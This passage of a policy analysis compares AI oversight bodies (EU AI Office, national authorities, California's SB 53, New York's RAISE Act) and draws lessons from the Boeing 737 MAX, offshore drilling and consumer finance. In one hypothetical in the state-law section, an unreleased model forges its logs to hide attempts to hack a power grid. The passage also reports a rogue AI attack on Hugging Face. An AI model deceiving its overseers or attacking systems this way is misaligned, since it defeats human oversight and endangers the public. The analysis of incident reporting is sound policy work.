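The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act suggests a case could take years. It opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect in 2023, but none of its early cases produced a fine in the first year, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025, nearly two years after that case began.

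In both incidents, the Office followed up on failures that the companies had already disclosed, so its record so far does not show whether it can find failures itself. It could, however, demand more information than the companies had chosen to share, while CAISI and its partner agencies responded with voluntary recommendations.

### Staff, pay and computers

Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, slightly short of its target of 140. Two of its six units, one for regulation and one for safety, do most of the enforcement work. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 working on the Act as a whole. For comparison, METR employs about 30 people and mostly studies one kind of risk, that from AI agents.

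Low pay makes it harder for the AI Office to fill vacancies. Its senior technical jobs pay the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AISI, which recruits from the same small group of people, and $241,000 to $422,000 or more in the European offices of leading AI companies. The Commission's slow hiring procedures and efforts to balance nationalities also make hiring harder.

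The Office also needs a lot of computing power to test frontier models, and its plan for getting that power is unclear. AISI has priority access to British supercomputers. If the Office rents from a commercial cloud provider, it may have to run sensitive tests on machines owned by a company it supervises.

The July amendments require the EU to give the Office "adequate resources" but leave the amount to the ordinary budget process. They also let the Office recover enforcement costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems. However, the Office has to pay its investigators long before a successful case allows it to recover those costs.

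### Medical devices and their assessors

In the EU, the maker of a higher-risk medical device pays a notified body, usually a private company, to check the product and the maker's quality system. National authorities approve these bodies and monitor their work. The EU has no equivalent of the FDA's central clearance for medical devices.

The AI Act adds its requirements to this existing check. For example, the notified body already examines whether software that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays is safe and does what its maker promises. Once the high-risk rules apply, the same body will also examine the training data, activity logs, human oversight arrangements, and defences against cyberattack. The maker can keep all of this in one quality system and deal with one assessor.

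An assessor who knows devices well may know little about machine learning. The amended Act lets existing notified bodies assess compliance with the AI requirements if the authority that approved them has already checked certain qualifications. These bodies must apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for devices begin. If many apply near the deadline and some fail, manufacturers may have to wait for an assessor.

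The EU is also returning some AI regulation to sector law. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws, including those for medical devices, already protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that the matching AI duties can stop applying. For machinery, the EU has gone further and removed most of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission will add similar requirements to the machinery rules, due to apply by August 2028. This should reduce duplicate paperwork, but the same flaw in an AI model could eventually fall under different rules in a factory robot and an X-ray tool.

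### One credit model, two supervisors

Banks face a more difficult overlap. A large bank in the euro area might use one formula to estimate each borrower's chance of default, then use the results to decide who gets a loan and to calculate how much capital to hold against losses.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest euro-area banks, must approve the formula for calculating capital. Its examiners check whether the estimates are accurate, because a bank that underestimates defaults will hold too little capital. The ECB added a chapter on machine learning to its guide for these models in July 2025, according to Financial Investigator's *The EU AI Act is here, what’s next?* (2026).

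Using the formula to judge loan applicants is a high-risk use under the AI Act. Once the Act's rules for such uses apply, a national authority will check whether the data are biased, whether staff can overrule the formula, and whether the bank keeps adequate records. The Act exempts models that calculate capital from the high-risk category, but this does little to separate the two supervisors' work, because banking law expects a bank's capital model to play an essential part in its lending decisions. The aim is for the bank to rely on the same estimates it shows its supervisor.

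The two could pull the bank in opposite directions. In a deliberately simple example, the formula considers how long applicants have held their current job:

- Of 10,000 applicants, 5,000 have short job histories and a 6 percent default rate. The other 5,000 have a 2 percent default rate.
- The bank rejects anyone whose estimate is above 5 percent. It lends only to the second group and expects 100 defaults.
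- The AI authority finds that the job-history question penalises women returning from parental leave, and tells the bank to remove it.
- The formula can no longer distinguish the groups and estimates 4 percent for everybody. The bank lends to all 10,000 and expects 400 defaults.

The new estimates are still right on average, but the ECB could reasonably object that the formula no longer separates safer borrowers from riskier ones. The AI authority could just as reasonably reply that the bank should find a fairer way to tell them apart.

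Soon after negotiators agreed on the Act, the Risk.net article *Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks* reported fears of a "supervisory turf war". Policy insiders worried that the Commission's new role could conflict with the ECB's supervision of models.

Under the AI Act, the national financial supervisor normally oversees a bank's high-risk AI and can build the AI checks into its existing inspections, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*. A country may choose a different authority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Banks that meet certain duties under financial law also count as meeting the matching duties under the AI Act. The European Banking Authority, which develops common rules for EU banks, told the Commission that financial law already covers key requirements of the Act, as Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact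 of AI regulation on financial services* reports. The July amendments also keep these systems outside the AI Office's supervision, even when a bank builds the underlying model itself.

"Chaos" therefore looks too strong a word, at least for a clash between the Commission and the ECB, but a smaller problem remains between the ECB and the national authorities. The European Central Bank (2026) said in a formal opinion in March that it does not enforce the AI Act, and warned that banks might get conflicting guidance from supervisors who examine the same model at different times. It accepted that even good information-sharing would not fully remove the conflict.

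Information flows mostly from national AI authorities to the ECB. Authorities that supervise banks are supposed to report relevant findings to it, but secrecy rules prevent the ECB from sending its own findings back. If its examiners discovered that the bank's training data left out thousands of rejected applicants, the AI authority might have to repeat the investigation to learn this. The ECB proposed wording to fix the problem, but the July amendments left the relevant articles unchanged, which is hard to defend in a law meant to simplify compliance.

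The ECB also wanted the EU to stop treating simple statistical formulas as high-risk when banks use them for credit scoring. It argued that anyone can see how much weight such a formula gives each factor. That makes discrimination easier to find but doesn't prevent it. Even a formula this simple could treat the returning mothers in the example unfairly. The amendments did not change the list of high-risk uses, so the ECB didn't get this exemption either.

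### Responsibility split among many parties

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act spreads responsibility for AI agents so widely that no participant sees the whole risk. They call this the "many-hands problem".

Suppose a Spanish retailer uses an agent to screen job applicants. A French software firm built the agent on an American developer's model, and the agent checks applicants' backgrounds with a search tool from a fourth company. The tool confuses some applicants with other people with the same name, and the agent rejects those applicants.

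| Party | Overseer | What it may not know or control |
|---|---|---|
| American model developer | AI Office | How the retailer uses the agent |
| French software firm | National authority | How the model behaves in unusual cases |
| Spanish retailer | National authority | Why the agent rejected someone |
| Search tool company | Outside the Act's main categories | What the agent does with its results |

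The French firm must design the agent so that people can oversee it, and must explain to the retailer how to do this. But Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act doesn't clearly oblige the retailer to carry out all those measures. The retailer has one of the weaker duties to watch for rejected applicants, even though it is best placed to see them.

Reporting may fail too, because companies only have to report a serious incident once they can establish a link to their model or system. In this case the retailer might blame the agent, the French firm might blame the search tool, and the tool company might blame the way the agent used its results. Each could honestly say it lacked the evidence to be sure.

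An authority may also struggle to tell whether the high-risk rules apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40 percent did not fit clearly into one of the Act's categories. Companies usually classify their own systems, so they will probably put many unclear cases in the category with fewer duties.

The paper suggests collecting information from all these parties in the AI Office or another central body. This seems right, because only someone with several companies' records could trace the rejected applicants back to the search tool. It would also add work for an office that already seems short of staff. And the Office would not always have to act on what it learned, because the Act expressly requires national authorities to respond to serious incidents involving high-risk systems but lets the Commission decide whether to act on incidents involving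 models.

### Spain and Germany under the same law

Each EU country chooses its own national authorities. Spain created a dedicated AI agency, AESIA, while Germany chose its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which already oversaw telecommunications, post, energy and railways. Germany's approach is more common internationally, since about four in five of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped have mandates older than general-purpose AI.

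Spain's government acted first, approving AESIA's statutes in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. The agency started work in A Coruña in 2024 with initial funding of about €5 million. Spain also ran a trial in which companies prepared twelve high-risk systems for the new rules. In December 2025, AESIA published sixteen practical guides based on the trial.

Germany missed the EU's August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities, and its cabinet approved the necessary bill only in February 2026. The Bundesnetzagentur had already opened an AI help desk for companies in July 2025. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a September 2025 draft of the law proposed 100 posts for AI work at the agency, which employs roughly 3,000 people.

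The difference in timing between Spain and Germany doesn't show that a new agency is faster than an established regulator. Germany's government collapsed in late 2024 and the country held an election the following February, which delayed legislation of every kind, and the Bundesnetzagentur needed parliament to grant its powers. The money and staffing figures don't show it either, because Spain's €5 million was start-up funding and Germany's 100 posts were only a proposal.

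The two designs are also more alike than they look. Spain's draft law on AI governance divides oversight among AESIA, the data protection agency and financial supervisors. Germany's bill leaves banks to the financial regulator, BaFin, and creates a centre inside the Bundesnetzagentur to provide other authorities with AI expertise. In both countries, an official examining the bank's credit formula would probably work for a financial supervisor and might need technical help from another institution.

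It's too early to say which country catches more failures, because neither can enforce the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027. Guides and help desks show only that an authority is preparing companies for the rules. The first useful comparison will be how many technical specialists each country has by then, and how quickly they answer sector regulators' requests for help.

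## California and New York: similar duties, different enforcers

California and New York may offer a useful comparison sooner than Spain and Germany. Both states have passed laws that put nearly the same safety duties on frontier developers, but the laws send the developers' reports to very different offices. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, while New York's go to a new AI office inside the department that regulates banks and insurers.

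In both states, an elected attorney general has to sue for the largest penalties. The states differ more in who reads the reports and who can write further rules.

### Two laws with mostly the same text

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

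New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The changes weakened the law and brought it closer to California's. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

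The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share their main definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

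Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also tell the state, normally every three months, about any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a model carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or a model evading control.

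California and New York require nearly identical frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical, but New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California requires only a description of how they approach it. A careful developer could still write one document for both.

### A new office in an older department

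New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is a new office built for AI inside an existing agency, the Department of Financial Services, which dates from 2011. Since 2017, the department has required financial firms to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, so it knows how to run a confidential reporting system, but it has had much less reason to learn how to test frontier models.

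DIGIT can write regulations, including new reporting requirements. It also registers large developers and can fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to register. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for even the smallest of them. The ban on operating a frontier model in New York without registering is probably a stronger incentive. But the Act gives DIGIT no power to refuse registration on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

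Large developers must pay DIGIT's operating costs, which should make its funding more secure than CAISI's. But the law sets no minimum budget, and the state doesn't appear to have published a budget or a headcount. On 21 September Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at an AI security company. That experience prepares him well to check whether developers have filed the right documents, but the office will also need engineers to judge whether the developers' risk assessments are any good.

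New York is building AI expertise in two places. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit in her own office, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). She had chosen its leader and was still hiring staff.

SB 53 creates no equivalent office and charges developers no fee. The Office of Emergency Services reads the incident reports, the attorney general sues violators, and the Department of Technology recommends each year whether to update the law's definitions. The emergency office already houses the state's cybersecurity centre, so it is a reasonable place to send a report about hacking. But all three spend most of their time on other work, and SB 53 doesn't require any of them to hire an AI specialist.

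### One incident in both states

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue uses an unreleased frontier model to maintain its software in San Francisco and New York. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers discover that the model has forged its activity logs to hide its failed attempts to break into a power company's control system. Nobody had been testing the model for deception.

Both laws require reports of a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition covers events that have already caused harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The forged logs would probably qualify.

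| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The developer | The developer |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery: 16 March | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened: 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| Who reviews the report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |
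| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states would also require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The two deadlines could be further apart than they look. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering" an incident, so the company might argue that it discovered this one only when it finished an internal investigation. In New York, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

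The incident itself wouldn't break either law, but the company would face a penalty if it reported late, misled the public about the risk, or failed to follow its own safety framework. If it reported to both states on 10 March, it would be on time in California and six days late in New York. If its framework promised live monitoring it had never installed, both attorneys general could sue. Two first-violation penalties would total at most $2 million, or 0.1 percent of its revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3 percent.

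Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but both laws apply these penalties only to large developers. A small company that concealed the forged logs would have broken the law but would not face a fine for it.

Neither law expressly gives the reviewing office power to inspect the model or order a fix. Either office can pass the report to its state's attorney general, who has wider powers to investigate, but neither has to. New York's law requires DIGIT only to "consider" doing so. An official could therefore read about the forged logs and file the report without taking further action.

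SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious concerns to California's attorney general, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The RAISE Act has no equivalent section, although James's office has publicised a portal for whistleblowers in technology companies.

### California's first year

SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, an early test of the law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, called that a mistake. The definition helps explain the gap, because it often excludes break-ins that injure nobody and do less than $1 billion in damage.

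New York copied the definition, so its law may have the same gap, but DIGIT might be able to narrow it through its power to add reporting requirements. California's emergency office can make rules under SB 53 only to accept equivalent federal reporting standards, so a broader duty there needs a new statute. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By early December, Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator had introduced a bill with stronger safeguards and "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, 2026, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

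Bonta acted under existing law. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

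No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Public nuisance is a much older legal doctrine than SB 53, and states have used it against polluters and opioid companies. The case therefore supports the argument that existing institutions can act on AI harms that a new statute misses. It is weaker evidence that they can find such harms, because OpenAI had itself disclosed the attack about four months before the suit.

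The number of incidents developers have reported to California is not public. SB 53 exempts individual reports from public-records law, and the emergency office's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028. Neither state had published a summary by early December.

### What the reports could measure

Once both laws apply, the number of incident reports each office receives will be a poor measure of which state is better at catching failures, because the same companies will be reporting to both. If New York received nine reports and California six, the extra three might be suspected incidents that turned out to be harmless. California could also receive more reports than New York, because New York's law covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. An incident with an internal model used only in San Francisco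 might never be reported to DIGIT.

Comparing the reports sent to California and New York can't show what share of incidents developers detect, because both sets depend on the developer's own monitoring. Suppose a developer has ten incidents in a year, notices six, and reports all six to both states. The two lists would match perfectly, and someone comparing them might conclude that California had heard about every incident, even though both lists would be missing the same four. Reports from employees, outside testers or the public, which both offices can accept, would be a better check.

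Reporting speed has a similar problem. A company that has to finish a report for New York within three days will probably send it to California the same day. California's average reporting time could then fall sharply in 2027 even if its emergency office changed nothing. Only the 2026 reports will be free of New York's influence, but the models have changed so quickly that even a comparison between the two years would be rough.

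Because the same companies operate in both states, researchers could more easily compare how the two offices handle the same report. They could look at how soon each office replied, whether its questions revealed anything the developer had left out, and whether it alerted the attorney general. They would also need to know how many technical staff each office had. If the developer then fixed a flaw, it would be hard to tell which office had prompted the fix, because one fix would protect people in both states.

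The required summaries won't contain most of this information. In its annual report, DIGIT may include anything it considers relevant to frontier safety, so it could publish figures on its own follow-up. SB 53 requires only combined, anonymised information about the incidents from California's emergency office.

New York's decision to house its AI office within its financial regulator could also help other states. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Keshav Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential AI reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. A new standalone AI office would have had to create such a channel first.

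### The threat of federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on AI. President Trump has wanted it to do so since at least December 2025, when he signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order also created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy.

An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs Congress to pass a statute or a court to rule against the state. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and no court appeared to have blocked either one. New York was preparing to enforce its law in January.

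A White House official told Spangler in September that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". This is a weak objection to these two laws, because New York rewrote its Act largely to match California's, and a developer that meets New York's deadline will usually meet California's as well. The worry is fair in general, and California evidently shares it on a smaller scale, since SB 53 bars the state's cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

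The objection will get stronger if the states' laws diverge. Illinois has a frontier AI law that takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. DIGIT and California's new bill could each add requirements that the other two states lack.

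Congress could also set national rules without abolishing the state ones, for instance by adopting the outside audits in the unfinished Great American AI Act. Both state laws already allow for a federal reporting system. If the state office accepts a federal standard as equivalent, developers can comply by meeting that standard instead. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of every incident report at the same time as they send it to the federal government. California's law has no such requirement, so its emergency office might learn about an incident only if federal officials chose to pass the report on.

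## Aviation, offshore drilling and consumer finance: what earlier reorganisations show

The oldest AI bodies described so far date from 2023, so nobody can yet judge how they will perform over a decade. Three American cases from other industries have longer records. In aviation, a regulator founded in 1958 had to judge new software. In offshore drilling, the government broke up an agency after a disaster. In consumer finance, Congress gave a new bureau duties that had belonged to several existing agencies.

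### Aviation: how Boeing came to certify its own work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an American airliner before it enters service. The agency lacks the staff to check every part, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the checking, often to the manufacturer's employees. Other countries do the same. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how the practice grew. Under a programme dating from 2005, the FAA authorises a whole company, and a unit inside that company checks designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA's own engineers were supposed to concentrate on new or safety-critical designs and leave familiar, low-risk ones to the unit.

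The FAA delegated far more than that for the 737 MAX. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification plans, about a third. Boeing had 79 of 91 by November 2016 and all of them by March 2017, when the FAA certified the plane, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

The systems Boeing approved included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. MCAS was software that pushed the nose back down by moving a surface on the tail. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the plane met the air. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

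A false reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

### What the FAA did not know

Boeing employees decided in June 2013 to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA agreed to the description.

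| Information | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a 2012 simulation, and called the result "catastrophic" | At least four of the FAA's representatives knew | No evidence that any of them passed it on |
| Boeing made MCAS more powerful in March 2016 | The programme's leaders approved the change | Test pilots learned of it, but the engineer reviewing the safety assessment did not |
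| Boeing reassessed the hazard after that change | Kept as an internal document | Never received |
| Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | Made the request hours after approving the stronger version | Agreed, believing that MCAS still worked as first designed |

The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself but handed final approval to Boeing late in the process, as Insurance Journal (2020) reports. The agency did not do its own detailed analysis until January 2019, more than two months after the first crash.

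The Transportation Department's inspector general found in a 2021 audit that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. This is more troubling than a finding of broken rules, because it means the process allowed a company to keep its most important safety analysis to itself. The House committee's staff likewise noted that some failures to tell the FAA did not violate its regulations.

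Delegation can be safe. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers were doing most of the certification work on their own aircraft. Delegation seems to work well for familiar technology, where the regulator and the manufacturer both know what to test. It worked badly for MCAS because the FAA gave new systems more scrutiny but relied on Boeing, which would pay for that extra scrutiny, to describe the system.

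The employees who did the delegated work were also in a difficult position, because they acted for a government agency but depended on the company for promotion, even when they slowed down a valuable programme. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA already had a safety mandate, the power to refuse a certificate, and decades of experience. A new aviation agency that relied on the same documents from Boeing would probably have missed MCAS too. The FAA lacked independent information and, at times, the will to use its own experts. The House committee's staff found cases where FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists and sided with Boeing.

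Boeing's penalties before the 737 MAX crashes were small relative to its profits. In 2015 the FAA settled 13 enforcement cases against the company for $12 million, with another $24 million due if it failed to improve. Boeing's gross profit reached nearly $20 billion in 2018. In January 2021, after the crashes, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA, most of it compensation to airlines and victims' families. Prosecutors charged one employee, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

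### Investigators who certify nothing

Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations of the two crashes, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part because the plane was American-made. The NTSB investigates accidents but doesn't write operating standards or certify aircraft, so it had no earlier approval of its own to defend.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had decided that a false MCAS activation was a manageable hazard. In a simulator, Boeing made the tail surface move as it would under a faulty MCAS and watched how pilots coped. But it didn't simulate the failed sensor, which would also have set off a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Crews on the real flights had to handle several problems at once, rather than the single one the test pilots faced. Boeing rated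 the hazard "major", the second-lowest of four categories.

Investigators could compare Boeing's assumption with flight recorder data from three flights, because the Lion Air plane had suffered the same fault the day before it crashed. All three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. On the first flight, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit saw what was happening, and the crew switched off the power to the tail surface and landed safely. The captain later reported several warnings but not that the crew had switched off the power, so the next crew didn't learn what had saved the plane.

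Investigators can explain a failure clearly, but they depend on others to act. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including better methods for testing how pilots will respond. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already concluded in 2002 that existing ways of assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

A bank could easily repeat Boeing's mistake with AI by assuming that an employee watching an AI agent will notice a bad payment and stop it within seconds. The bank would need to test that assumption with an employee who is also dealing with other alarms, as the pilots were.

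### What the 2020 law changed

Congress rewrote the rules in December 2020. The Office of Senator Cantwell's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability* summarises the main provisions:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to do so.
- The FAA may not delegate work on safety-critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave.
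- The FAA approves and removes the company employees who act for it, and assigns them advisers from its own staff.
- Supervisors who harass or threaten those employees face civil penalties.
- FAA staff may no longer earn bonuses for meeting certification schedules driven by manufacturers.

Congress also authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical experts. The law left certification with the FAA and delegation in place, but gave the FAA a right to information it had lacked. It also partly returned to the arrangement before the 2005 programme, when the FAA approved individual representatives.

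The results have been mixed. The page for the 2021 audit still lists two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations as open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on certifying changes to existing designs, which is closely tied to what went wrong with the MAX. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was deciding whether to let the plane fly again.

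In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. This was a manufacturing fault, which the 2020 reforms to design approval were less likely to catch. That October, an audit by DOT OIG (2024) found weaknesses in how the FAA identified and resolved production problems at Boeing. It made 16 recommendations and reported that the FAA still struggled to handle allegations of undue pressure.

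Staffing remains a problem elsewhere in the FAA. Behm (2026), in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, told Congress that a third of inspector posts were vacant in the office that oversees United Airlines, and that turnover among managers in the SkyWest office had caused the FAA to lose institutional knowledge and delayed the correction of problems. Both offices oversee maintenance, not certification, but their staffing problems show that an old regulator can lose expertise through ordinary departures as well as political cuts.

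Most AI overseers, including the EU's AI Office and the FDA, depend on developers for information, as the FAA depended on Boeing. Two additions based on the 2020 law could be useful: requiring developers to disclose unfavourable internal tests, and giving the government a say in who does any delegated checking.

The comparison with aviation has limits. An airliner takes years to design and changes slowly after that, while a developer may update an AI model every week. A plane crash is also impossible to hide, and international rules require an investigation. The harm is harder to notice when an AI system wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants, and unless someone requires the system to keep logs, investigators may have no equivalent of flight recorder data.

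### Offshore drilling: splitting an agency in three

Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and inspected their rigs. The payments came to billions of dollars a year, so the agency had a reason to keep companies drilling. On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

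A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the department to split the agency.

| Job | New body | Began work |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting revenue | Office of Natural Resources Revenue | October 2010 |
| Planning and leasing | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management | October 2011 |
| Safety and environmental enforcement | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) | October 2011 |

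The presidential commission on the disaster reported in January 2011 that the old agency's missions had conflicted, but also that the agency had too little money and technical expertise. Just before the blowout, the crew misread a negative-pressure test, which shows whether a cemented well is leaking. Federal rules neither required the test nor explained how to interpret it, so a separate safety bureau enforcing the same rules would have found no violation in the crew's misreading.

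The department began requiring negative-pressure tests in October 2010, a year before BSEE opened, so the new bureau can't be credited with any safety gain from that rule.

Staffing is just as hard to interpret. An Interior Department review in September 2010 counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or about 55 facilities each. The government then hired dozens more inspectors, Congress raised the inspection fees that oil companies pay, and some specialists became eligible for higher salaries. Meanwhile, companies removed many old platforms. With 2,000 facilities left, the original 55 inspectors would have had only about 36 each.

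The Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that the department still had trouble hiring and keeping specialists because industry paid more and federal hiring was slow. In 2016, five years after BSEE opened with staff from the old agency, the GAO reported that the bureau's internal restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement, and that the bureau was still using investigation policies from before the disaster.

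Accident records can't show whether the split made drilling safer. The last comparable blowout in US waters was off Santa Barbara in 1969, about 40 years before Deepwater Horizon. If such disasters happen at random about once every 40 years, the chance of a decade without one is about 78 percent. Ten years without such a blowout after 2011 would therefore have been likely even if drilling had become no safer.

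Smaller incidents are more common, but the industry was changing. Using data from before the split, Muehlenbachs, Cohen and Gerarden found in a 2013 study in *Energy Policy* that each extra 100 feet of water raised the probability of a reported incident at an average platform by 8.5 percent. As companies closed shallow platforms and moved into deeper water, the risk at each remaining platform could rise while the total number of incidents fell. The 2014 drop in oil prices also reduced drilling.

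The split did remove a conflict of interest, which is the closest parallel to AI oversight. The EU's AI Office also promotes AI, and CAISI also defends American developers against foreign regulation. Neither collects royalties from the companies it examines, so the financial pressure is weaker, but the offshore case is still a reason to assign promotion and testing to different people.

Splitting an agency also creates a new handover. Since 2011 one bureau has reviewed a company's plan to explore for oil and another has reviewed its application to drill the well, so each needs to know what the other has found. Because Salazar created the bureaus by order, a later secretary could rearrange them the same way. The presidential commission had wanted a safety agency whose director served a fixed term, which would have offered more protection from political pressure.

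### Consumer finance: a bureau with one job

Before the 2008 financial crisis, protecting borrowers was a secondary duty at several agencies. Since 1994 the Federal Reserve had held the legal power to ban unfair mortgage practices by any lender, but it didn't issue broad rules until July 2008, after the mortgage market had collapsed. The commission that investigated the crisis called this a "pivotal failure". The Fed had plenty of economists, but it gave the work low priority.

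In 2010 Congress moved consumer protection duties from seven agencies to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which opened in July 2011. Advocates of a dedicated AI agency, such as Hilbert, have since taken the bureau as a model. The bureau could write rules, examine large banks, and sue banks and other lenders. It brought its first public enforcement case in July 2012, two years after the law passed, when it ordered Capital One to refund about $140 million to customers whom call-centre staff had misled.

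By early 2025, the bureau counted about $21 billion in relief for consumers, including refunds and cancelled debts. A single 2022 case against Wells Fargo accounted for more than $2 billion of it. The total is strong evidence that the bureau used its powers, but it doesn't show what share of violations the bureau caught, or what the older agencies would have achieved with the same budget and legal powers. The bureau could act against "abusive" practices, a category Congress added in the law that created it, and had authority over payday lenders that no federal agency had routinely examined before.

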